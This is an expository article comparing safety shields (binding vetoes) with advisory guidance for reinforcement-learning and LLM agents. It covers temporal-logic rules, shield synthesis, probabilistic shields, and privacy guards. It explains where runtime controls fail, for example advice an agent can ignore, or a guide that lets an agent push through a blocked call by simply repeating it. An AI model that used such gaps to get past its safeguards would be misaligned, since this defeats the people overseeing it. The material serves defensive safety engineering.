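# Safety shields and proactive guidance: whether suggestions can replace vetoes for LLM agents

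## Shields, guidance and what separates them

A safety shield is a software component that enforces a written rule while an agent runs, by stopping any action that would break the rule. Engineers compute the shield from a formal version of the rule. Guidance is a looser family of methods that point the agent toward acceptable actions before it commits to a bad one. It can come from the same formal rule or from a trained model that writes advice. Researchers first built shields for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. They have since applied both shields and guidance to LLM agents, which are large language models that act by calling tools such as an email client or a booking system.

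*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a case where the choice between a shield and guidance matters. Emily has sent her assistant David the time of a meeting and her ID number. Mike, who works for Emily, asks David for both. An LLM agent answers David's messages, and it should give Mike the time but not the number. With a shield, the software waits until the agent drafts a reply containing the number and then vetoes it, which means it refuses to send the reply and the agent cannot bypass the refusal. With guidance, the agent is told to send the time and leave out the number after Mike's request arrives but before it drafts anything.

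A veto keeps the number safe, but Mike doesn't get the meeting time unless the agent tries again and does better. With advice, Mike probably gets the time, but if the agent ignores the advice, nothing stops the number from reaching him.

### Two loops

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state $s_t$ at each time step $t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a numerical reward $r_{t+1}$. A policy is a function from states to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) models the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a reward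 function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Nothing in this loop forbids any action, and shields fill that gap. A designer can penalize a disaster, but an agent that learns by trial and error may have to cause the disaster a few times to learn about the penalty, and a large enough reward elsewhere can still outweigh it.

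An LLM agent runs a similar loop in text. Its context starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer wrote, and grows to include the user's messages and every tool call with its result. A tool call is a structured request to run an operation, such as reading an inbox or sending an email. The model writes a call, the surrounding software executes it and appends the result to the context, and the model uses the updated context to write the next call. The loop repeats until the model writes a call that ends the run. Wen and colleagues write the context after $t$ steps as $\{p_0, u_1, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_t, o_t)\}$, with system prompt $p_0$, user message $u_1$, tool calls $a_i$ and results $o_i$.

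The context plays the part of the state and the tool call plays the part of the action, but the two loops differ in two ways that matter for anyone who wants to constrain the agent. First, the agents in the early shielding work choose from a short, fixed list of actions, and a program can check every one, whereas an email has a free-text body, and no program can list all the acceptable emails. Second, a controller in a physical environment has to act at every step, because something like the inflow valve of a water tank is always either open or closed. An email tool can return an error and let the agent try again.

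Wen and colleagues compare defences that act at different points in the LLM agent's loop. A developer can add fixed privacy instructions to the system prompt. A guard can check each tool call the agent proposes and allow or block it. Their guard is a second language model, and a blocked call returns only an error that mentions a privacy violation. An instructor, also a separate language model, can read each new tool result and add advice to the context before the agent's next call.

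### Rules about "never" and rules about "eventually"

The two halves of the instruction in the meeting example are different kinds of rule. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, "The library never lends one copy to two readers at the same time" is a safety property. "Anyone who requests a book eventually gets a chance to borrow it", which comes from the software newsletter Computer Things, is a liveness property.

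Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Take a run $\sigma$ to be an infinite sequence of states and a property $P$ to be the set of runs that satisfy it. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and no continuation can repair it:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

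$P$ is a liveness property if no finite beginning $\alpha$ ever rules it out:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Under the second definition, liveness is awkward to enforce because an observer can never point to the moment of violation. However long a reader has waited for the book, it could still arrive tomorrow. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If the book must arrive within two weeks, the library has irreversibly broken the requirement on day fifteen. A safety property has a last moment before the violation, when a veto can act. But as Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a veto can prevent every violation without the user getting anything they asked for.

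Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Withhold the ID number and send the meeting time", withholding the number is the safety property and sending the time is the liveness property.

To compute with such rules, researchers usually write them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Most of the examples below come from a travel-booking manual that *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) formalizes for an LLM agent. The example for X comes from Alshiekh and colleagues, who describe a water tank whose inflow valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

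- **G** (always): $\mathbf{G}(\text{short} \to \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{flight})$. Once a distance check has returned less than 500 km, the agent never books a flight for that route.
- **F** (eventually): $\mathbf{F}(\text{train booked} \vee \text{flight booked})$. At some point a booking succeeds.
- **X** (next): $\mathbf{G}((\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \to (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open}))$. A valve that opens in the next second stays open for the two seconds after that.
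- **W** (weak until): $\neg\text{booking}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{distance check}$. The agent makes no booking until it has checked the distance, and none at all if it never checks.

Weak until keeps only the safety part of ordinary "until", which also requires the second event to happen eventually (a liveness claim). An agent that sits idle therefore satisfies the last rule.

The meeting example becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{number sent} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{time sent}$. That formula can be written in a few seconds, but the logic takes two harder judgements as inputs. The first is whether a given email makes "number sent" true, since the agent might spell the number out in words or attach a file that contains it. The second, which is harder still, is whether Mike was entitled to the number. That depends on who is asking whom and for what purpose, a view of privacy that the literature calls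 contextual.

LLM agents have an advantage here because their runs end. Anand and colleagues evaluate their formulas over finite runs, so a booking still missing at the end is a definite violation. Up to a preset number of calls, their system refuses to let the agent end the run with an obligation unmet. In effect, "eventually book" becomes "never finish without having booked", which a veto can enforce. The veto still can't make the booking happen, since the agent can make useless calls until it reaches the limit. Terminology also varies between papers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), applies "safety property" to any temporal formula that an agent's plan has to satisfy, including ones that Lamport would have called liveness properties.

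### Timing, force and content

People tend to use "veto" for something that comes late, can't be refused and only forbids, and "guidance" for something that comes early, leaves the decision to the agent and suggests what to do. These are three separate choices, and a designer can make each one without the others:

- Timing: does the method act before or after the agent chooses?
- Force: is it binding, so that it takes effect whatever the agent does, or advisory, so that it works only if the agent follows it?
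- Content: does it specify what is forbidden, or what to do next?

The two original kinds of shield differ mainly in timing. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and substitutes a safe action if the choice was unsafe. In the tank example, the tank holds 100 litres, the inflow can reach two litres a second, and the valve has to stay open for three seconds once it opens, so Alshiekh and colleagues find that opening it above 93 litres risks an overflow. At 95 litres, with the valve closed, a preemptive shield allows only "close". A post-posed shield lets the agent pick "open" but keeps the valve closed, and the agent can't override either shield.

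A preemptive shield intervenes as early as advice does and binds the agent as firmly as a veto. If a vendor calls a safeguard "proactive", the agent may still be able to ignore it, because the word describes only the safeguard's timing.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) states the equivalence formally. Both kinds of shield come from the most permissive strategy that still keeps to the rule, and computing them takes the same work. Timing does have practical effects during training. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a software tool offering both kinds, a post-posed shield works with any learning algorithm, while a preemptive one needs an algorithm that can handle having some actions removed. However, a post-posed shield may bias what the agent learns, because the action the agent chose is sometimes not the one that earned the reward.

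The reverse combination, late and advisory, also exists. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents a guide for customer-service agents that intercepts an unauthorized change to a customer's records and sends back a correction. After one interception, it does not intervene again until the customer's next message. The first interception looks like a veto, but over the whole exchange it is closer to a strong reminder, because the agent can get the same call through by repeating it immediately.

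The table lists the main methods. A strategy template, in the fourth row, compactly describes many rule-following strategies at once by specifying which actions to never take, which to eventually stop taking, and which to take again and again.

| Method | Timing | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive shield | Before the choice | Binding | Which actions are safe |
| Post-posed shield | After the choice | Binding | What is forbidden, plus a safe replacement |
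| Guard that only refuses | After the choice | Binding | What is forbidden |
| Strategy template | Either | Depends on delivery | What is forbidden and what to do next |
| Written advice | Before the choice | Advisory | Mostly what to do next |

Unlike the others, a template specifies only content, so someone still has to decide how to deliver it. *Follow the STARs* (2025) uses templates as runtime shields for reinforcement learning policies. Anand and colleagues deliver the same template to LLM agents in two ways. Their prompt shield refuses an unsafe call and returns text that names a better one, so the refusal is binding and the suggestion is advisory. Their token shield also works while the model is still writing the call. It sets the probability of text that can only lead to an unsafe tool to zero and raises the probability of text that leads to a useful one. The increase is neither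 clearly binding nor clearly advisory, because it takes effect even if the model would have ignored written advice, yet the model can still choose something else.

"Safe" in the first row means only that an action keeps to the rule. A preemptive shield lists every such action, including pointless ones. At 50 litres, if the valve has been in its current position long enough, the list contains both "open" and "close" and gives the agent no information about which is better.

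A binding shield can still be wrong. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that a shield makes decisions safe within the assumed model of the environment. If the real inflow were three litres a second, the tank could overflow even if the shield worked as designed.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles Mike's request correctly nine times out of ten still fails Emily one time in ten. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced Pass^k, the probability that all $k$ independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, a task's Pass^k is $p^k$, so at 90% per run, the probability that five runs all succeed is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. By contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, which is 99.999% for the same agent and five runs. Pass@k suits code generation,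 where tests can pick out the one good answer, but it is close to useless for privacy.

A benchmark's Pass^k is an average of powers, so you can't calculate it from the average success rate alone. In the airline tasks that Kang and colleagues ran, an agent without any safeguard succeeded on 64% of single runs and had a Pass^4 of 46%, well above the 17% predicted by raising 0.64 to the fourth power. This is probably because the agent nearly always gets some tasks right and nearly always gets others wrong. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that this kind of shared variation can only raise Pass^k above the average success rate to the kth power, so the 59% is a minimum for an agent that averages 90%.

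The estimates are also fairly imprecise. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and report Pass^5, which counts a task only if all five runs succeeded. With around 40 to 60 tasks per domain, the standard errors are often 7 or 8 percentage points, so a five-point gap between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

Advice is the least reliable protection over many runs. If an agent follows its advice on 99% of runs and the failures are independent, the chance that it never leaks anything over 100 runs is about 37%. A shield that works from a correct rule and a correct model doesn't have this problem, because it blocks every attempt to break the rule. A guard built on a language model does, because it can fail to issue a refusal, even though the agent can't get past the refusals it does issue.

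## Building a shield that vetoes unsafe actions

Shields descend from work on computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider described security automata, which watch a running program and halt it just before the first step that would break a policy, such as sending data over a network after reading a private file. Halting prevents the program from finishing its remaining work. Edit automata, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proposed a few years later, can also suppress a single action or insert a missing one and then let the program continue. A controller that has to produce an output at every step can't halt, so Bloem, Könighofer, Könighofer and Wang (2015) worked out how to compute a component, which they called a shield, that corrects the controller's outputs. Alshiekh and colleagues then adapted the idea to agents that are still learning.

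### From a written rule to a list of allowed actions

Building a shield requires a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The method doesn't depend on the agent's internals, so it works equally well whether the agent is a lookup table or a neural network with millions of parameters. It has five steps, which are carried out once, before the agent starts acting.

The first step turns the rule into a safety automaton, a small machine that reads the run one step at a time, stores just enough about the past to check the next step, and has an error state that it can never leave. For the water tank, which must also never run dry, the three-second rule requires the automaton to track the valve's position and how long ago it last moved. A run follows the rule exactly when the automaton never reaches the error state.

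In the second step, an engineer writes an abstraction of the environment, another automaton that describes what could happen next and leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule. Water flows into the tank at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and it flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second at all times. Each second, the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. The abstraction leaves out probabilities and the heater's energy use, which the agent is trying to minimize. It has to be conservative, meaning that it must include everything the real tank can do, though it may also include behaviour the tank never shows.

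The third step combines the two automata into a game. Each game state consists of one state from each automaton. In each turn, an imaginary opponent representing the environment picks an observation $\ell$, the agent picks an action $a$, and a transition function $\delta$ gives the next game state. The agent loses if the rule's automaton reaches its error state. The agent wins outright if the opponent does something the abstraction rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

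The fourth step finds the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the opponent does. The algorithm starts with the set $F$ of states where nothing has gone wrong yet. It then repeatedly discards any state from which the opponent can force the game out of the set:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \forall \ell\; \exists a:\; \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W_i \,\}.$$

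Each pass can only remove states, and there are finitely many of them, so the process stops. Whatever remains is $W$.

Only the last step differs between the two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield outputs every action that keeps the game inside the winning region:

$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,\ell) = \{\, a : \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W \,\}.$$

A post-posed shield also receives the agent's choice $a$. It passes $a$ on if $\delta(g,\ell,a) \in W$, and otherwise outputs a fixed action $a'$ for which $\delta(g,\ell,a') \in W$. The construction ensures that $a'$ is safe, but not that it is useful for the task.

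### The water tank with numbers

In the tank abstraction, the level must stay between 1 and 99. If the valve is open and has to stay open for one more second, the level could rise by 2, so the first pass discards every such state with a level above 97. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, the level could rise by 4, so the second pass discards every such state above 95. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the tank, where the level can fall by a litre a second while the valve is closed.

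| Valve position | Seconds it still has to stay there | Levels in the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| Open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| Closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| Closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| Either | 0 | 1 to 99 |

Both limits that Alshiekh and colleagues give now follow. Opening the valve adds up to 2 litres in the first second, with two more seconds to go, so the level must be at most 95 after that second and at most 93 before the valve opens. Closing the valve loses up to 1 litre in the first second, again with two more to go, so the level must be at least 3 after that second and at least 4 before the valve closes. The three-second totals agree, since $93 + 3 \times 2 = 99$ and $4 - 3 \times 1 = 1$.

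A simpler safeguard might check only whether the next action breaks the rule immediately. At level 94 it would let the agent open the valve, since the tank would not overflow within the next second. Two seconds after the valve opened, the level could be 98. Keeping the valve open would then risk an overflow, and closing it would break the three-second rule, so no acceptable action would remain. The shield vetoes the opening at 94, three seconds before anything could go wrong. A shield computed this way looks as far ahead as the rule requires, although people sometimes describe vetoes as purely reactive and guidance as the method that looks ahead.

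### What the guarantees depend on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of these shields. The first is correctness, which means that every run the agent, shield and environment produce together follows the rule, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. This follows almost directly from the definition of the winning region, since every state in it has an action that leads to another state in it. The guarantee holds only if the run starts inside the region. For example, no shield can prevent a violation if the tank starts at level 98 with the valve locked open for another second.

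The second property is minimal interference, meaning the shield vetoes an action only when it has to. For any vetoed action, the proof constructs an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which every move the abstraction permits has a nonzero probability. Taking the vetoed action there would give the agent a nonzero chance of breaking the rule, whatever it did afterwards.

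Making a shield "as permissive as possible" is a meaningful goal only because safety rules have a single most permissive controller. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that other kinds of rule, such as liveness properties, lack one.

Both guarantees hold only relative to the abstraction, which can be wrong in two ways. If it allows behaviour that the real environment never produces, the shield stays safe but vetoes more than necessary. For example, if the tank's real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, the shield would still forbid opening the valve at 94, even though the level could reach only 98.5. If the abstraction omits behaviour that the environment can produce, the safety guarantee no longer holds. In the game, any event that the abstraction rules out is a win for the agent, so the shield has no plan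 for what to do after one. The shield can at least detect such an event, which proves that the abstraction is wrong, and an engineer could use that to trigger an alarm.

Neither guarantee limits how long a shield may stay in control after it intervenes. This matters when one fault can put the controller and the shield out of sync. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) builds shields for rules with real-time deadlines and adds versions that hand control back in finite time or within a fixed time limit.

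### Getting the veto to the learner

A shield changes what the agent experiences during training, and there are several ways to arrange this. With masking, which is how a preemptive shield usually works, the agent's probabilities for unsafe actions drop to zero and the remaining ones scale up to sum to one:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)},$$

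where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one. Replacement is what a post-posed shield does. Projection is a kind of replacement for actions that are numbers, such as steering angles, and picks the safe action closest to the one the agent wanted.

As a compromise, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield picks an action itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. For example, if the agent ranks turning left first and going straight second, and only turning left is unsafe, the agent goes straight instead of being given an arbitrary substitute.

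When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent can either record a penalty for the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, which is harmless as long as the shield keeps correcting them. Proposing a ranked list of actions also speeds up learning, because the agent can update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

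A shield doesn't stop a learning algorithm from converging. To the agent, the shield is part of the environment, and a Markov decision process combined with a shield is another Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary ones also converges on this one. This holds under two conditions. First, the agent has to observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's (for the tank, how long the valve has been in position), because otherwise the same action in the same apparent state could have different effects. Second, when the shield chooses a replacement action, it has to draw it from a probability distribution that doesn't change over time.

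### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four small domains. Computing each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less.

In a 9×9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A 15×9 version replaced the bombs with a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. A robot trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the maximum reward. In the larger grid, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for actions the shield corrected found the best path. Robots that submitted a single action or received penalties learned worse paths.

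The second domain was a simulated car learning to drive clockwise around a block, with a neural network choosing its heading. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same. In the water tank, both shielded and unshielded agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

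These results show that a shield needn't slow learning, though the domains were easy to shield. The grid worlds had exact models, and the Seaquest shield read the oxygen level and the submarine's depth directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. Extracting those facts from the pixels would be harder, and mistakes in doing so would undermine the safety guarantee.

### Comparing masking, replacement and projection

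*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports a more systematic comparison. The team trained agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilize a simulated quadrotor under random disturbances, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods used the same set of provably safe states, so any difference came from how each method applied the veto to the agent.

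Agents using any of the three methods never broke the safety rule, while the unprotected agents did so even after their training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement with a randomly chosen safe action earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. This is likely because projection moves every unsafe choice to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries edge actions far too often, whereas random replacement spreads the agent's exploration over the whole set. Masking may have done worse partly because Krasowski and colleagues' implementation for continuous actions requires the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the full set of actions, which can exclude many safe actions.

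Projection has another drawback, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. When many unsafe actions map to the same safe one, they produce the same outcome, so the agent can't learn which was closer to being right. The effect is worse when the projection is built into the policy than when the agent treats it as part of the environment. One remedy the paper studies is adding a penalty to the built-in version.

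Penalties also helped in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments. For both replacement and projection, penalizing corrected actions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and these agents beat the average unprotected agent. The result in the 15×9 grid world was the opposite, possibly because the tasks differ. A quadrotor hovering at its target is well inside the safe set, so a penalty near the edge doesn't lower its reward, while the robot's best path in the grid world may have run close to the opponent. For a new task, it's worth testing training with and without the penalty.

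### Why the shield has to stay on after training

Alshiekh and colleagues warn that an agent trained behind a post-posed shield, which replaces unsafe actions the agent proposes, may still need the shield after thousands of episodes without breaking the rule. If the agent receives the replacement's reward, a policy that is optimal with the shield in place can include unsafe proposals. If it receives a penalty, it will probably make fewer of them, but nothing guarantees that the final policy contains none.

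*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) reports how agents performed after their shield was removed. The agents played a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other crash. The shield blocked any move whose risk of a collision in the near future exceeded a limit, set at either 1% or 50%. Some agents also lost 100 points for each blocked move, so that they could learn which moves were dangerous. The table gives the results for the most aggressive agents, each of which played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

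| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| 1% shield | 698 | 906 |
| 1% shield plus penalties | 776 | 919 |
| 50% shield plus penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the agents were tested without a shield, the one that had also trained without one clearly did best, because it had crashed many times and learned from it. Penalties closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for a move that might lead to a crash several moves later is a less clear signal than the crash itself. With the shield on, all four agents won about equally often. Their differences were about what chance would produce over 1,000 games, so the shield made up for whatever the agents had failed to learn.

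This evidence comes from one game, but the mechanism is general. A veto prevents the experiences from which the agent would have learned to act safely without it. If an agent trains behind a shield that is later replaced with advice, it will probably need the shield more than an agent that trained without one.

### Whether a shield lowers the best achievable reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that overriding an agent's actions need not limit how well it can eventually perform, though many researchers have assumed it must. The paper's setting is robotics, where states are usually continuous and researchers call shields safety filters. The counterpart of the winning region is the largest set $\Omega^*$ of safe states within which some policy can keep the system forever. An action is safe in a state if every possible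 next state lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

Any policy run through the filter behaves safely, so an agent trained behind the filter can't do better than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. The best performance achievable behind the filter therefore equals that of the best safe policy. The theorem adds that if training behind the filter gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the resulting policy, run with the same filter, is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. The agent needs no information about the filter.

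The comparison is with the best *safe* policy. If the only high-reward route breaks the rule, the rule reduces the achievable reward whatever filter is used. The theorem also requires a perfect filter, because one that vetoes even a few safe actions may rule out the best safe policy. The other assumptions are milder: the agent starts in $\Omega^*$, the rewards are bounded, and the environment's behaviour doesn't change over time.

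In the experiments, a simulated car in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate $\Omega^*$ because exact methods for computing it don't scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the benchmark has more than 40.

One filter relied only on the network's output and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the unfiltered methods. The other simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a state known to be safe. Because a stopped car is safe in these tasks, this check is sound even if the network's output is wrong, and there were no violations in any of the five runs per task. With either filter, the car's final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods, and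 the simulation-based filter did noticeably better in the circle task. The experiment also suggests that a learned component can propose the emergency manoeuvre, as long as something more reliable checks that it leads to a safe state.

### Shields for risky environments

Everything so far has assumed that the agent can avoid a violation with certainty. Often it can't. If a floor is slippery enough that a robot could slide into a pit from any tile, the winning region is empty, and a shield that insists on certainty has nothing to allow. Probabilistic shields tolerate a limited risk instead. They need a model with probabilities, and they compute the risk of each action as the chance of a violation within the next $h$ steps, assuming that the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as possible:

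$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p^{\min}_{h-1}(s'),$$

where $p^{\min}_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation in the remaining $h-1$ steps from $s'$.

The designer then must choose how much risk to accept. With an absolute threshold $\lambda$, the shield allows any action whose risk is at most $\lambda$. If no action qualifies, it allows only the safest one, so the agent always has an action it can take. Könighofer and colleagues also define a relative threshold $\delta$, which allows an action $a$ if $\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a)$ is at most the risk of the safest action.

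Suppose a snake at a crossing can choose between three corridors with collision risks of 2%, 5% and 40%. An absolute threshold of 10% allows the first two. No corridor meets a threshold of 1%, so the shield allows only the first, which has the lowest risk. A relative threshold of $\delta = 0.5$ allows risks up to twice the minimum, or 4%, so only the first corridor qualifies. At $\delta = 0.25$ the limit rises to 8% and the second qualifies too. Because a relative threshold scales with the lowest available risk, it can give odd results. If the safest corridor had a risk of 30%, $\delta = 0.5$ would allow one with a risk of 60%. If the safest corridor had no risk, any positive $\delta$ would block every corridor with any risk at all.

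Either way, the threshold applies to each decision, not the whole run, so the small risks it allows add up over a long run. A strict threshold can also hurt performance. In the Snake experiments, a 1% limit kept some agents away from apples that were only slightly dangerous, and the opponent sometimes finished its own apples first.

### Computing the shield while the agent runs

A shield computed in advance has to cover every state the agent might reach, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Könighofer and colleagues avoid this by computing the shield while the agent runs. In their two-snake game, a snake in a corridor has no decision to make until the next crossing. The software uses that time to build a small model of everything that could happen over the next few steps, including every move the other snake might make, and calculates the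 risk of each exit before the snake arrives.

With a horizon of up to 17 steps, each of 200 such computations took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. An earlier shield for a similar game took about six hours to compute in advance, with a horizon of only 10 steps. However, the time grows exponentially with the horizon, and there is no upper limit on how long a single computation can take, so the method suits agents that can wait.

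A short horizon can also let the agent reach a state where no safe action remains. In the water tank, opening the valve at level 94 causes no violation for two seconds, so a shield with a two-second horizon would allow it and leave the agent in such a state. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, but this is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee safety beyond the horizon.

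The safety rule sometimes changes during a run. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a place it must never enter. Corsi and colleagues compute a separate shield for each possible obstacle beforehand and combine the relevant ones when the robot's sensors detect something. The combined shield starts from the actions that all the individual shields allow. This can leave a state with no allowed action, for example when one shield allows only "left" and another only "right". The algorithm therefore removes such states, then the actions that lead to them, and repeats this until no such states remain. To stay safe between updates, the robot treats everything outside its sensor range as an obstacle. Updating took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch.

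### When the shield itself is wrong

If a shield wrongly marks the best action as unsafe, the agent can never take that action or learn that it was the best, whereas an agent can ignore bad advice. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) points out this risk for any shield that contains errors, and it's particularly serious for shields learned from data.

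Their own method records every disastrous combination of state and action in a table and vetoes any repetition. If the entries are correct, the table never blocks a safe action, and a fleet of agents can share it so that each mistake happens only once. But the table cannot prevent a mistake the first time, and it is useless in continuous environments, where the same state practically never recurs. A neural network trained on the same mistakes could recognize similar situations in advance, but it would sometimes block safe actions and sometimes fail to block a recorded mistake.

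It can also be hard to tell which action was the mistake. If a car is already going too fast to stop before a cliff, the mistake was accelerating a few seconds earlier, and a table that listed the last action instead would veto the wrong one. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent gets this information from an outside source, such as a simulator or accident investigators. A shield computed from a model doesn't need it, because the winning region identifies the last action where a different choice could still have kept the agent safe.

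Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, take a more cautious approach to environments whose behaviour is unknown. They use recorded transitions to estimate a set of states in which the agent can stay for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and shrink the estimate to allow for statistical error. The engineer must supply a safe set to start from and a list of features known to describe the environment's behaviour well enough. The proof covers one evaluation of a set fixed beforehand, with fresh data for each stage of the calculation. In practice, people would want the agent to keep updating its shield from the same growing pool of data, but Hashimoto and colleagues say the guarantee would then need further argument.

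### Tools in 2026

For years, using a probabilistic shield meant writing a model in a specialist language, running a command-line program and connecting its output to the training code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library that reduces this to a few lines of code. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, and a wrapper around the training environment enforces the result. The library stores these risks, so the user can try another threshold without repeating the analysis.

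The paper's threshold comparison uses a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, where the agent has a 10% chance of slipping north or south. Agents trained with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both reached a high reward early and fell into the lava only a few times. Agents without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, so their reward was not evidence that they had become safe. In another grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and the shield allowed only actions that carried no risk, whatever the opponent did. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to stay away from the opponent. Each result is an average of five runs in a small environment.

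The library generates the model automatically for grid worlds of this kind. For other environments, the user has to write the model and a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states. A mistake in that function makes the shield check the wrong state, even if it computed the risks correctly. The library also has to list every state explicitly, which for now limits it to small state spaces.

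## Building guidance from a synthesized strategy

A safety shield lets an agent stay safe forever without doing its job. For example, a warehouse robot might be required never to drive into a loading pit and to keep returning to its charger. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield only from the safety part of a specification, so their method would use only the rule about the pit. If the robot parked in a corner and never moved again, the shield would not intervene.

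In temporal logic, the full instruction is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{pit} \wedge \mathbf{GF}\,\text{charger}$. $\mathbf{GF}$, "always eventually", means that however long the run has lasted, there will be another visit to the charger.

### Keeping the goal within reach

A slightly stronger shield would also block any action that puts the charger permanently out of reach, such as driving through a door that opens only from one side. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes shields like this. An engineer specifies assumptions about the environment and the guarantees the agent must meet in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that takes much less computation than the full logic. The shield then keeps the agent in states from which it can still meet every guarantee, as long as the assumptions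 hold. But the shield doesn't make the agent meet them, so the parked robot still passes if the route to the charger is open.

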